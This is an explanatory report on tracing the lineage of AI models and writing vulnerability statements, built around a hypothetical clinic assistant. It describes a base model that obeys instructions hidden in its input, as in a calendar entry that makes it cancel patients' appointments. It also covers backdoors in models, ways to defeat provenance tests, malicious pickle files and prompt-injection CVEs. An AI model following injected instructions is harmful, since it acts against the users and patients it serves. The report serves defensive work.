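If the contractor had only renamed Alder-8B, comparing hashes would reveal it, since identical files have the same hash under any name. But hashes can identify only exact copies, because fine-tuning, merging and quantising all change them. In *TensorDex*, a design for storing models more compactly, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that if even one byte changes, hashes can't show what a file still shares with its earlier version.

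Hashing each tensor, or block of numbers, in a model file helps a little. If fine-tuning left some layers untouched, their tensors would still match the base model's exactly. An earlier storage system, ZipLLM, uses such matches to store shared layers only once. Matching tensors would not help the clinic, because the contractor quantised its model.

### How often publishers name the base model

On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the base model in the `base_model` metadata field, which a tool could copy into the pedigree fields of a bill of materials. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the site's record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system".

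Lan and colleagues examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable base-model metadata in only 25.8% of them. Among the top fifth of models by downloads, 54.3% lacked it, and below the 40th percentile the share was consistently above 88%. Models trained from scratch, which have no base model to declare, explain little of the gap, because Lan and colleagues report that fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of the site in 2025.

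Some declarations are wrong because users copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misstate the lineage. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens across the whole site. The nearest figure comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which analyzed more than 800,000 models and their cards. About 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model's origin. The remaining cards often named the root of the family instead of the immediate parent. After reading 500 of them, the researchers estimated that fewer than half named the actual parent, which would be about a fifth of all the models.

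Knowing the root model is enough to trace a flaw only if the flaw entered there. If the card for `clinic-desk-8b-q4` listed only Alder-8B as its base, the clinic could act on a disclosure about Alder-8B but would miss one about `clinic-desk-8b`, the fine-tuned model in between.

When the metadata field for the base model is empty, a deployer can sometimes find the base in the model card's text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models whose base was on record, with the metadata removed. A simple program listed every model name mentioned in each card, and the list included the correct base for 54.3% of the models. Models with a recorded base probably have better cards than most, so the success rate is likely to be lower for other models on the hub.

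Another approach is to infer missing links from the declared links around them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that this approach suffers from the same sparse metadata and becomes unreliable when developers merge several models into one.

### The shape of the dependency graph

Researchers can map the dependencies between software packages, but an equivalent graph is missing for models. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) collected 13,486 packages for building and running language models from the package indexes PyPI and NPM, and linked them by 28,704 declared dependencies. The nodes are libraries and tools, not models. About 72% of the graph's dependency trees have fewer than five packages, while a few huge trees hold over three quarters of all the packages. The five most connected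 packages average 1,207 dependents each.

How far a flaw spreads therefore depends heavily on where it sits in the graph. Hu and colleagues linked 180 known vulnerabilities to the graph and found that critical ones reached an average of 142 packages at the second layer of a dependency tree and 238 at the third. The `transformers` library, which many programs use to load and run models, directly or indirectly affects more than 1,300 other packages.

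Hu and colleagues could build this graph because package developers have a practical reason to declare dependencies. If they leave one out, the package manager doesn't install it, and the program may fail on a user's machine. Model developers don't have this incentive, because a model runs normally even if its `base_model` field is empty.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes an equivalent for models, a graph in which each node is a model and each directed edge is a change to the weights that turned one model into another. With a complete atlas, anyone could follow the edges from Alder-8B to its descendants, but most of it is still uncharted. Tracing the lineage of base models also takes effort. For *Model Maps* (2026), researchers reconstructed the ancestry of 15 well-known model families by hand from their technical reports, which would not scale to millions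 of repositories.

### How flagged models spread on Hugging Face

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the descendants of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, which they took from a January 2026 snapshot of Protect AI's database. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, used `base_model` tags to find parents and derivatives, and looked for the names in Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users.

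"Flagged" here means that the scanner found one of three threats in a model's files: malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file, a backdoor hidden in the network's structure that a particular input triggers, or unsafe operations that the model uses while running.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models involved | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
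| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images, from repositories that refer to a flagged model |
| Declared parents | 3,765 (22.2%) | 57 of these models have a parent that is itself flagged |
| Declared derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Only 1.5% of the flagged models with a declared parent had a flagged parent. In most of the other cases the problem probably arose in the derived model's own files, although the scanner may have missed problems in some parents. The derivatives are concentrated among a few parents, much like the dependents in the package graph. Four of the 136 reused models account for 206 of the 419 derivatives, and one of them, the image-recognition model YOLO11, accounts for 100.

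The count of 419 is almost certainly too low, because it includes only derivatives whose publishers declared the parent. If developers who reuse these models declare the parent as rarely as publishers across the site do, the true number would be about 1,600. This is a rough guess, since these developers may be more or less careful than average.

The figure of 43 out of 419 is also not the rate at which derivatives inherit a flaw, because the total does not distinguish unscanned derivatives from clean ones. Nguyen and colleagues looked closely at one flagged sentiment classifier with 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Only four had moved to safetensors, a format that stores numbers and a description of them but no code. The others had kept the older format, which can carry code, and the scanner had not examined most of them.

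The references in code also measure only possible exposure. The most frequently mentioned flagged model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated testing, and a name in a source file doesn't prove that anyone runs the program. Nguyen and colleagues therefore checked a smaller set of Python projects and found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed the program to that model's particular flaw, without the relevant safeguard. They found no step that verified the model's origin in any of the recurring code patterns.

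These figures concern flaws in files and network structure, and don't apply to behavioural flaws. A scanner that examines files cannot tell that Alder-8B follows instructions hidden in its input, because nothing in its file looks unusual. The researchers left threats the scanner doesn't cover, such as poisoned training data, outside the study's scope. Behavioural flaws also spread differently from malicious code. A developer who loads an infected model, fine-tunes it and saves the result as safetensors leaves the malicious code behind, but copies any behavioural flaw along with the weights unless the fine-tuning happened to remove it. The study shows that flagged models are widely reused and that the links between them are poorly recorded, but it doesn't estimate how many deployments share a base model's bad behaviour.

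### Comparing weights

A deployer who has a product's weights can compare them with those of a suspected base model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the base model's weights only slightly, whereas two models trained independently from random numbers have different weights even if they do the same job equally well.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small internal calculations that can be reordered without changing the model's answers, as long as the connecting weights are rearranged to match. Similar units in two independently trained models should therefore be in the same positions only by chance. For each unit in one model, the test finds the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs occupy matching positions. It then calculates a p-value,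 the probability of an agreement at least this strong if the models were independent.

The test identified Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2 even after its developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). But anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that realigns the units first. It withstands shuffling and works on models of different sizes, but no longer gives an exact p-value. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

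A deployer may have dozens of candidate base models and not want to download them all. The modelDNA tool by Bin Adil and Aamir reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a model of roughly 15 gigabytes, always from the same positions, and compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models. It reports a match if the estimated probability is at least 90% and an inconclusive result if it is between 50% and 90%.

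The tool can also handle the kind of file the clinic has. Bin Adil and Aamir tried it on a copy of Mistral-7B quantised to about four bits per weight. On a scale where 1 means the sampled weights point in exactly the same direction, the copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool still finds the parent at this level of compression, but it can't reliably distinguish a quantised copy from a light fine-tune. It doesn't unpack some other quantised formats, and it found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48.

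A similarity score means little without knowing how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

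Tests that compare models' internal states while they process text can mistake unrelated models for related ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on seven model families. Two methods that compare weights found 92% and 94% of the related pairs and made no false matches. Three that compare internal states found every related pair, but at the usual threshold they also matched between 71% and 100% of the unrelated ones. This was partly because the similarity measure gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of 1. Correcting the formula lowered that score to 0.001, but unrelated trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80, presumably because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. The paper's own method, which measures how much each layer changes the internal state, separated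 related from unrelated pairs without error.

### Merged and distilled models

A merged model has several parents, so its deployer needs to follow several sets of disclosures. Most merging methods take a weighted average of the parents' weights, or something close to it. If *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are samples from the same positions in the parents, then

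*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, with the α values adding up to 1.

Bin Adil and Aamir solve for the α values, the parents' shares in the mixture. The parents are usually fine-tuned from one base model and so are nearly identical, which would make a direct calculation unstable. Subtracting the base model's sample from both sides of the equation leaves only what each fine-tuning changed, which is easier to tell apart. For Monarch-7B, the calculation gave shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the publisher's listed shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

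The calculation needs a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list can give a misleading result. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of one model, the calculation assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. The tool also did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, because two of its parents were too alike and the merging method had added a lot of noise.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a distilled model is trained on the original's answers and does not copy its weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model as independent of the original, but a model distilled from Alder-8B might still have inherited some of its flaws.

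### Comparing answers

A deployer who can't see a model's weights has only the text it produces as evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test designed partly for organisations that learn of a problem in a base model and must find out which of their other models derive from it. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and the possible parent and records how often both choose the same next token. It then compares the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way. It reports descent only if the suspect's agreement with the possible parent is significantly higher than with every control.

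The test's precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, depends heavily on the choice of controls. On a varied set of small models, using only four randomly chosen controls cut precision to below 10%. Coding models agree with each other more than with a general model, so without a coding model among the controls, an ordinary resemblance looks like descent. Adding prompts helps find more true descendants, but it doesn't solve this problem because it also makes the test sensitive to weak resemblances between unrelated models.

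The wording around a prompt can also affect the test's results. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) gave base models raw text and derived models the same text in a chat format, as a product would. Nikolić and colleagues' test and three others then performed little better than chance. When both models in a pair received raw text, Nikolić and colleagues' test ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma did.

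Stemma avoids the difference in format by asking multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues look for questions that the base model confidently answers wrong, with the same answer even when the options are reordered, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. They put 40 such questions to the suspect model and count how often it makes the same choices as the base model. Shared correct answers would be poor evidence of descent, since many unrelated models also give them.

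| Test | Access to the product | What else the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights of a candidate with the same architecture | Identified all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | Samples from candidate base models | Named 13 of 13 parents correctly, with no false matches in 107 other pairs |
| Tang and colleagues | Internal states | The candidate's internal states on the same private inputs | Accepted all 98 related pairs and none of 672 unrelated ones |
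| Nikolić and colleagues | Text output | Output from candidates and suitable controls | 90–95% of reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of derived models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text output | The candidate's scores for each possible answer, and an unrelated model | Found 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false-positive rate |

The perfect scores come from small or closely controlled sets. Even if the 107 pairs in Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark were independent, a run without false matches would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. Even a 1% error rate becomes a problem when the deployer has no particular base model in mind and has to test many. If the errors were independent, testing one product against 37 unrelated base models would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time.

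### When the model is behind a vendor's API

If the clinic instead bought its assistant from a vendor that runs the model on its own servers and accepts messages through an API (a programming interface), the clinic could still send Stemma's questions to the assistant. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models with different system prompts, sampling settings and added documents. It identified 93.5% of related pairs, with the same 1% false-positive rate.

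The clinic could run the test only for a suspected base model whose answer scores it can obtain, such as an open-weight one, and not for a closed model whose developer keeps those scores private. The product must also answer the test questions. An assistant limited to appointments might refuse general-knowledge questions, and Zhang and colleagues count an unusable reply as a mismatch, so a refusal would look like evidence of a different origin. They also assumed that the vendor isn't trying to evade the test. A vendor that knew where the questions came from could train the model to answer them differently.

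Clues that are easier to collect are less reliable. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contained, and models from the same family often divide text in the same way. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a test based on these counts worked perfectly on the examples used to develop it. It could assess only half of the new examples, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those it assessed.

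*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests for traces of a model's training data in another model's output. These tests can provide exact statistical evidence of descent, but they need the original training data and can require a great deal of output. The publisher of Alder-8B may be able to run them on a suspicious product, but the clinic would need the publisher's help.

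A vendor might also name its model truthfully and later replace it. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied services that relay customers' messages to a model. Such a service could answer the first turns of a conversation with the model the customer paid for, then switch to a cheaper one. The replacement tends to imitate the style of the conversation so far, which makes it harder to recognise. Long conversations also change the style of the genuine model, so some tests calibrated on fresh conversations wrongly flagged every honest session. Tian's test instead gives the same conversation history to a known copy of the claimed model and compares the replies. On two closed models it raised a false alarm in 5.6% of cases, and across six pairs of models it caught 81% of substitutions after four turns. The test can show that the vendor has switched models, but not which base model either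 one came from.

### Why a missing entry proves little

CISA's rule that a component missing from a bill of materials should be absent from the product depends on authors listing everything, but they usually omit lineage. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 products like the clinic's descend from Alder-8B, an invented figure, and that publishers declare a base model as rarely as they do on Hugging Face. About 52 of the 200 would name Alder-8B, and the other 148 would be among the 948 products that don't mention it. Finding no mention of Alder-8B therefore lowers the probability of descent only from 20% to about 16%.

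A negative result from Stemma would reduce the probability from 20% to about 3%, if its published error rates held for the product. That result would rule out only a close relationship in behaviour, so the product could still have been trained on some of Alder-8B's answers. A record that names a different base model is more informative than an empty field because the deployer can test the claim. Signed provenance records could add evidence for it.

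Until then, the clinic should treat undeclared lineage as unknown. After a disclosure, it only needs to test for the one base model named there, not reconstruct the product's full lineage. Nikolić and colleagues found this easier than searching among many possible parents. With a single suspected parent, their test's precision was close to 100%, though it missed about as many true descendants as it did in the wider search.

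## Do the existing statements work for flaws in serving frameworks and model files?

The clinic can act on a flaw in the software that runs its model without knowing which base model the product descends from. A supplier can write a VEX statement about a serving framework much as it would about OpenSSL. Model files are harder to cover, partly because the same weights can exist in several files.

### A loading flaw in PyTorch

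PyTorch, an open-source library for building and running neural networks, reads saved models with the function `torch.load`. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can write instructions that run any code. PyTorch therefore has a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, meant to load the weights and reject everything else, and its documentation treated this mode as safe.

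Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could still run commands on the computer that loaded it. According to OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), a copy of the advisory in a public vulnerability database, the flaw (CVE-2025-32434) affects every release of `pkg:pypi/torch` before 2.6.0, which fixes it. A product is at risk if it includes an older release and uses `torch.load` in this mode on a file that an attacker could have written or altered. A scanner that compares versions can check only the first of these conditions.

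Even that check can go wrong when a Linux distribution patches an old release, as CentOS did for Heartbleed. Debian fixed its PyTorch package in Debian 11 on 1 December 2025 and numbered the patched version `1.7.1-7+deb11u1` (OSV's *DLA-4389-1*, 2025). The newer version 1.13.1, in Debian 12, is still vulnerable according to Debian's *CVE-2025-32434*. A scanner that compared both version numbers with 2.6.0 would wrongly flag the patched one. A tool also has to recognize the same software under different names, since the Python package is `torch`, Debian's is `pytorch`, and the CPE name in OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the vendor as `linuxfoundation`.

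Ubuntu 22.04 includes PyTorch 1.8.1, according to OSV's entry for another flaw. That version falls between Debian's two, yet Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists it as "not affected". According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434*, the flaw affects none of Red Hat's supported products. Neither supplier gives a reason. Both may be right, but a customer can't tell whether Ubuntu's package lacks the faulty code or contains it where an attacker can't reach it.

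A missing statement also wastes time. In April 2025, Red Hat's security team opened a ticket about the flaw for Fedora's copy of torchaudio, an audio library that works with PyTorch. The ticket stayed open for eight months, until Alexander Lent pointed out that the flaw was in PyTorch and did not directly affect torchaudio (Red Hat, 2025).

### A video flaw in vLLM

vLLM is an open-source serving framework for language models. In February 2026 its developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778. An attacker who sends a malicious video link to a server running a video model can run commands on that server, and a default installation doesn't ask the attacker to log in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) includes an exemption: "Deployments not serving a video model are not affected."

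The attack combines two faults. vLLM's error messages reveal where data sits in the server's memory, and a media decoder that vLLM relies on can write outside the memory set aside for it. The decoder's fault has its own number, CVE-2025-9951, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*. Red Hat offers no workaround, so the remaining option is to upgrade. The Ohio Supercomputer Center deprecated all vLLM versions before 0.14.1 and made no exception for users without video models. Where upgrading is easy, moving everyone to a newer version is quicker than working out who is exempt.

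| | PyTorch | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-22778 |
| Component | `pkg:pypi/torch` | `pkg:pypi/vllm` |
| Affected versions | All before 2.6.0 | 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 |
| Conditions for harm | The program uses `torch.load` in restricted mode on a file an attacker could have written or altered | The server runs a video model, and an attacker can send it a request |
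| Fix | 2.6.0 | 0.14.1 |

### Two statements for the clinic assistant

Suppose the assistant's input filter is a small classifier that runs on PyTorch 2.5.1. Version 3.0 of the assistant downloads the filter's latest weights from a public repository as a pickle file and opens them with `torch.load` in restricted mode. In version 3.1, the contractor switched to a safetensors file, which a different library reads, and nothing else in the product calls `torch.load`. Both versions contain PyTorch 2.5.1, so a scanner raises the same alert for each. The contractor can respond with two statements in OpenVEX, a format explained in Chainguard's *What is OpenVex?*. The example uses invented names and omits the document's header.

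```json
{
  "statements": [
    {
      "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2025-32434" },
      "products": [{
        "@id": "pkg:generic/clinic-assistant@3.0",
        "subcomponents": [{ "@id": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1" }]
      }],
      "status": "affected",
      "action_statement": "Update to version 3.1. Until then, turn off automatic updates of the input filter."
    },
    {
      "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2025-32434" },
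      "products": [{
        "@id": "pkg:generic/clinic-assistant@3.1",
        "subcomponents": [{ "@id": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1" }]
      }],
      "status": "not_affected",
      "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
      "impact_statement": "All weights are in safetensors files, and no code in the product calls torch.load."
    }
  ]
}
```

The justification for version 3.1 is "vulnerable code not in execute path", the same as for the programs that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers. Before signing, the contractor has to search the whole product for calls to `torch.load`, including those inside the serving framework. Storing the weights as safetensors files is not enough to support this justification, because the framework may call `torch.load` on other data. A Red Hat advisory reproduced by GCVE, another vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM that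 let users submit prompts already converted into numbers, which vLLM passed to `torch.load` without checking them.

If the contractor had instead kept the pickle file but shipped it inside the product, with no way to replace it from outside, `torch.load` would still run. The right code would be "vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary".

A scanner that inspects each pickle file before loading would not justify CISA's "inline mitigations already exist", which amounts to a guarantee, because Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised code got past current scanners. CycloneDX has a more lenient code, `protected_by_mitigating_control`, for measures that only reduce the likelihood or impact of an attack. A tool that translated this code into CISA's statement would overstate the protection.

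Authors can also pick the wrong code by accident, as in the SPDX sample record. Chainguard's sample statement uses the code "component not present", but the reason given beside it, that a custom patch removed the vulnerable code, fits "vulnerable code not present".

For the vLLM flaw, suppose the clinic ran its text-only model on version 0.14.0. The contractor could again use "vulnerable code not in execute path", provided that no request to a text model can reach the video decoder. CycloneDX's code `requires_configuration`, for flaws that an attacker can exploit only if an option is set a certain way, fits better because it shows that the answer depends on a choice somebody could reverse. If the clinic later switched to a model that accepts video, the statement would become false without any change to vLLM.

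In both cases the contractor could avoid the argument by upgrading and declaring the new version "fixed", but that status covers only the vulnerability named in the statement. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* describes a second flaw in PyTorch's restricted mode, which the developers fixed in 2.10.0. Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 contains the fix for the first flaw but, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*, is vulnerable to the second.

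### Model files that can run code

PyTorch's restricted mode has to read a format that allows instructions and reject the harmful ones. Safetensors files contain no code for the loader to run. The loader could still have a bug, but a file that uses the format as intended can't make it run code.

Suppliers already publish VEX documents about loading flaws. CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer security response centre, links to one from Microsoft on CVE-2025-9905, a flaw in how the neural-network library Keras loads models. Microsoft marks one product as fixed and another as affected. This works because Keras is software with releases, whereas a malicious model file needs a statement about the file itself.

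Suppose an attacker had added code to the pickle file in which Alder-8B first appeared, and the publisher then republished the same weights as safetensors. The publisher could declare the old file affected and the new one fixed. The model's name would stay the same, and probably its version number too, since the model hasn't changed. Only the repository revision or the file's hash would distinguish the two files, so a bill of materials that lists just `alder-8b` version 1.0 would match both. Somebody has to compare the tensors to confirm that the weights are the same, and open the old file to convert it, which is safe only on an isolated machine.

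Users may still load the old file after the fix. If the publisher leaves both files in the repository, which one opens depends on the user's loading software. Other developers may also have packaged the old file already. Nguyen and colleagues found five repositories that shipped container images containing the same flagged sentiment classifier. And replacing the file doesn't undo what its code did when somebody loaded it, just as upgrading OpenSSL didn't recover keys that had leaked.

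The clinic's own model would not normally contain the attacker's code, because the contractor saved the fine-tuned weights to a new file. The contractor could therefore declare `clinic-desk-8b-q4` "not affected", with the justification "component not present". But the code would have run on the contractor's training machine, so the contractor should check that machine before vouching for anything made on it.

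None of this would help with Alder-8B's tendency to follow instructions hidden in its input. Converting the weights to safetensors doesn't change their values, so the converted model keeps all the behavioural flaws, and fine-tuning may not remove them either. The contractor could inspect the file to see whether it was malicious, but would have to test the model to find out whether it still had the behavioural flaw.

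A safe weights file doesn't make the rest of a download safe either. A model repository can also contain Python code that defines the model's structure, and some serving frameworks run it. According to Debian, vLLM versions from 0.10.1 to just before 0.14.0 ran such code at start-up without checking whether the operator had allowed it. Version 0.14.0 fixed that, but NVD (2026) describes a later flaw, present until 0.22.0, that also let a malicious Hugging Face model run code on the server. In both cases a hash of the weights would still match, because the attacker's code is in another file.

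### Containers, bundled libraries and copied code

Many organisations get vLLM in a container image, which packages a program with the other software it needs. Red Hat supplies such images and numbers them in its own way. The NVD record for the video flaw lists one image for Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.2 as unaffected from build 1772160593 onwards. That number appears to be a time in seconds since 1970, which would make it 27 February 2026, and a scanner can't compare it with 0.14.1. A Red Hat advisory on a different vLLM flaw, which GCVE reproduces, identifies an image by its SHA-256 hash. The hash identifies that image exactly, but hashes have no order, so a tool that finds a different image can't determine whether it is older or newer than the fix.

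Statuses can also change long after disclosure. On 29 June 2026, nearly five months after the video flaw became public, Red Hat added version 3.3 of the same product to the record as affected, with fixed builds. It also changed a more general entry for the product from affected to unaffected. A customer who relied on an earlier copy of the record would have missed both changes.

Libraries bundled inside other libraries are easier to overlook. The Python image library Pillow includes a copy of the image decoder libwebp. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, they could also reach it through Pillow, and Alpha-Omega (2025) warned that Pillow's users might not know they needed to upgrade. Pillow's package contains 16 bundled libraries, and common scanners find none of them, according to PEP 770, a Python proposal that lets developers put an SBOM inside a package. According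 to sethmlarson's *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, more than 300 projects have done so. Scanners could miss the decoder behind the vLLM flaw in the same way. A scanner might then match vLLM to CVE-2026-22778 but miss CVE-2025-9951 in another program that uses the same decoder.

Copied code leaves even less for a scanner to find. Oligo Security found that several serving frameworks used pickle in the same unsafe way to exchange messages over a network. Developers had copied the code between projects, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) traced the pattern to CVE-2024-50050, a flaw in Meta's Llama framework, and listed vLLM, SGLang, and software from Nvidia and Microsoft among the affected products.

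A supplier of one of those products, if asked about CVE-2024-50050, could truthfully have answered "component not present", since the product didn't contain Meta's framework, but the customer would still have been exposed to the same flaw. CISA's advice to list copied code as a dependency would help only if the developers remembered copying it. Otherwise, somebody has to find the flaw again in each project and give it a new CVE number.

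### Settings that decide exposure

Exposure to a framework flaw can depend on which model the framework runs. The vLLM video flaw requires a video model. Red Hat says another vLLM flaw, which lets an attacker crash the server with a tiny image, matters only for models that use a vision design called Idefics3. An AI-BOM could help here where an ordinary SBOM can't, because CycloneDX has fields for a model's architecture and input formats. A program could in principle use them to determine that the clinic's only model accepts text and that neither flaw applies. But the fields are optional and the advisories state both conditions in sentences, so a person would have to make the connection.

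Security settings are harder to capture. vLLM's `--trust-remote-code` option controls whether it may run code from a model's repository. An author can record the setting in CycloneDX, which has a data type for configuration, but neither CISA nor the G7 guidance requires it. Developers may also set the equivalent option in their own source code. Nguyen and colleagues found programs that, in a single call, named a flagged model and allowed its code to run. A list of components would show the model and the library but not that permission.

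Even an accurate record of the setting could mislead. From version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, two files in vLLM allowed remote code regardless of what the operator had chosen, according to NVD's entry for CVE-2026-27893. A supplier who declared a product "not affected" by a malicious repository because the option was off would have been wrong for any model that used those files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* seems to describe the same fault under a second number and ties it mainly to the NemotronVL and KimiK25 model families. A statement that names only one number might not clear an alert for the other, unless the scanner treats the two as equivalent.

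The PyTorch flaw poses a similar problem. CVE-2025-32434 is a failure of the restricted mode, so it doesn't cover a program that turns that mode off and loads pickle files without restriction. Such a program is at least as exposed to a malicious file, but this isn't a new vulnerability because the pickle format is documented as able to run code. The program's supplier could therefore declare it "not affected" by CVE-2025-32434, and the clinic's scanner would drop the alert.

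## How is a model flaw named so that a statement can refer to it?

The flaws in PyTorch and vLLM had CVE numbers, so a supplier's statement and a customer's scanner could use the same number for the same flaw. A VEX statement has to name exactly one vulnerability. If nobody has issued a number for Alder-8B's tendency to follow instructions hidden in its input, the contractor has to work out how to identify that flaw before it considers any status or justification.

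Software security once had the same problem. In 1999, each vulnerability database used its own names, so comparing the output of two vendors' tools took a lot of work, according to the CVE Program. Reports about model behaviour still largely lack shared names for flaws.

### Where one flaw ends and another begins

Suppose one researcher shows that a message formatted as a calendar entry can make Alder-8B cancel other patients' appointments. A second gets the same result with a message that claims to come from a doctor, and a third does it in Portuguese. These could be three flaws or three ways to exploit one. If each wording had its own number, the contractor would have to keep writing new statements, because attackers can always reword a message. A single number for "prompt injection" would be too broad, because almost every language model is susceptible to some degree and the clinic would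 learn very little from the statement.

Under the CVE Program's test for software, two problems should get separate numbers if they are independently fixable, meaning developers can repair one and leave the other in place. Heartbleed was one flaw, whatever attackers stole with it, because one length check fixed it. The test may be harder to apply to models, because retraining could stop the calendar trick, make the doctor trick less reliable and leave the Portuguese version unchanged.

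The rules also have defaults for uncertain cases. An authority should assign one number if it can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, but different numbers if it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code. A thousand attacks on Alder-8B might therefore share a number, while the same weakness in ten models of unknown lineage would get ten. The rules don't specify whether weights count as code. If weights do count, derived models that still have the flaw should share Alder-8B's number, as products with the same faulty library do.

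MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE Program's secretariat, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of weakness. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category added in April 2026, contains four:

- poor detection or handling of inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039)
- improper validation of a generative model's output (CWE-1426)
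- failure to neutralise input that goes into a language model's prompt (CWE-1427)
- insecure settings for running a generative model (CWE-1434)

The third fairly describes many prompt-injection flaws, but a VEX statement that cited it would identify only the type of flaw, not the specific one. MITRE acknowledges that common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

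### What the CVE Program accepts and refuses

The CVE rules don't exclude model flaws as such. Under a rule in place by 2024, numbering authorities must not decide whether to assign a CVE number based only on the type of technology, and the rule gives AI and machine learning as examples. The definition of a vulnerability covers "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. Authorities should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one if they can't reach a clear decision. On this reading, Alder-8B's tendency could qualify.

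Other rules exclude much of what people report about models. Behaviour with no security impact should not count, so an assistant that invents the clinic's opening hours gets no number. Getting round an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A message that gets past the clinic's input filter would therefore not normally get a number, and an authority could treat safety training that sometimes fails in the same way. This wording of the rule took effect on 25 August 2026. The 2024 version instead made an exception for a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails.

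According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, the CVE Program has had a working group on AI since August 2024. The group was drafting a position on AI-related vulnerabilities by 8 January 2025 (CVE Board minutes) and published a blog post on 18 February (CVE Program, 2025). Keller reports that, under an early distinction, prompt injection that merely bypasses detection generally doesn't qualify for a CVE ID, but prompt injection that produces a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, can.

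By the autumn the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads models. According to the CVE Board's minutes of 1 October 2025, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The August 2026 rules list no change specific to AI.

Much of the CVE Program's other AI work concerns the large number of software bugs that AI now finds, which was the subject of a forum in July 2026. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE identifiers to the vulnerabilities they discover, but it has no provisions for flaws in how their own models behave.

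A prompt injection flaw can receive a CVE identifier. CVE-2024-3303 describes one in GitLab, a software-development platform, that could let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, a restricted entry in a project's task tracker. The record, which CIRCL reproduces, classifies the flaw as CWE-1427 and lists the affected GitLab EE releases as those from 16.0 onward that come before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 in their respective series. The attack depends on a language model following the attacker's instructions, but the summary lists only GitLab releases and does not identify the model. Customers can therefore check whether they are affected by comparing version numbers, as they could for a flaw in OpenSSL.

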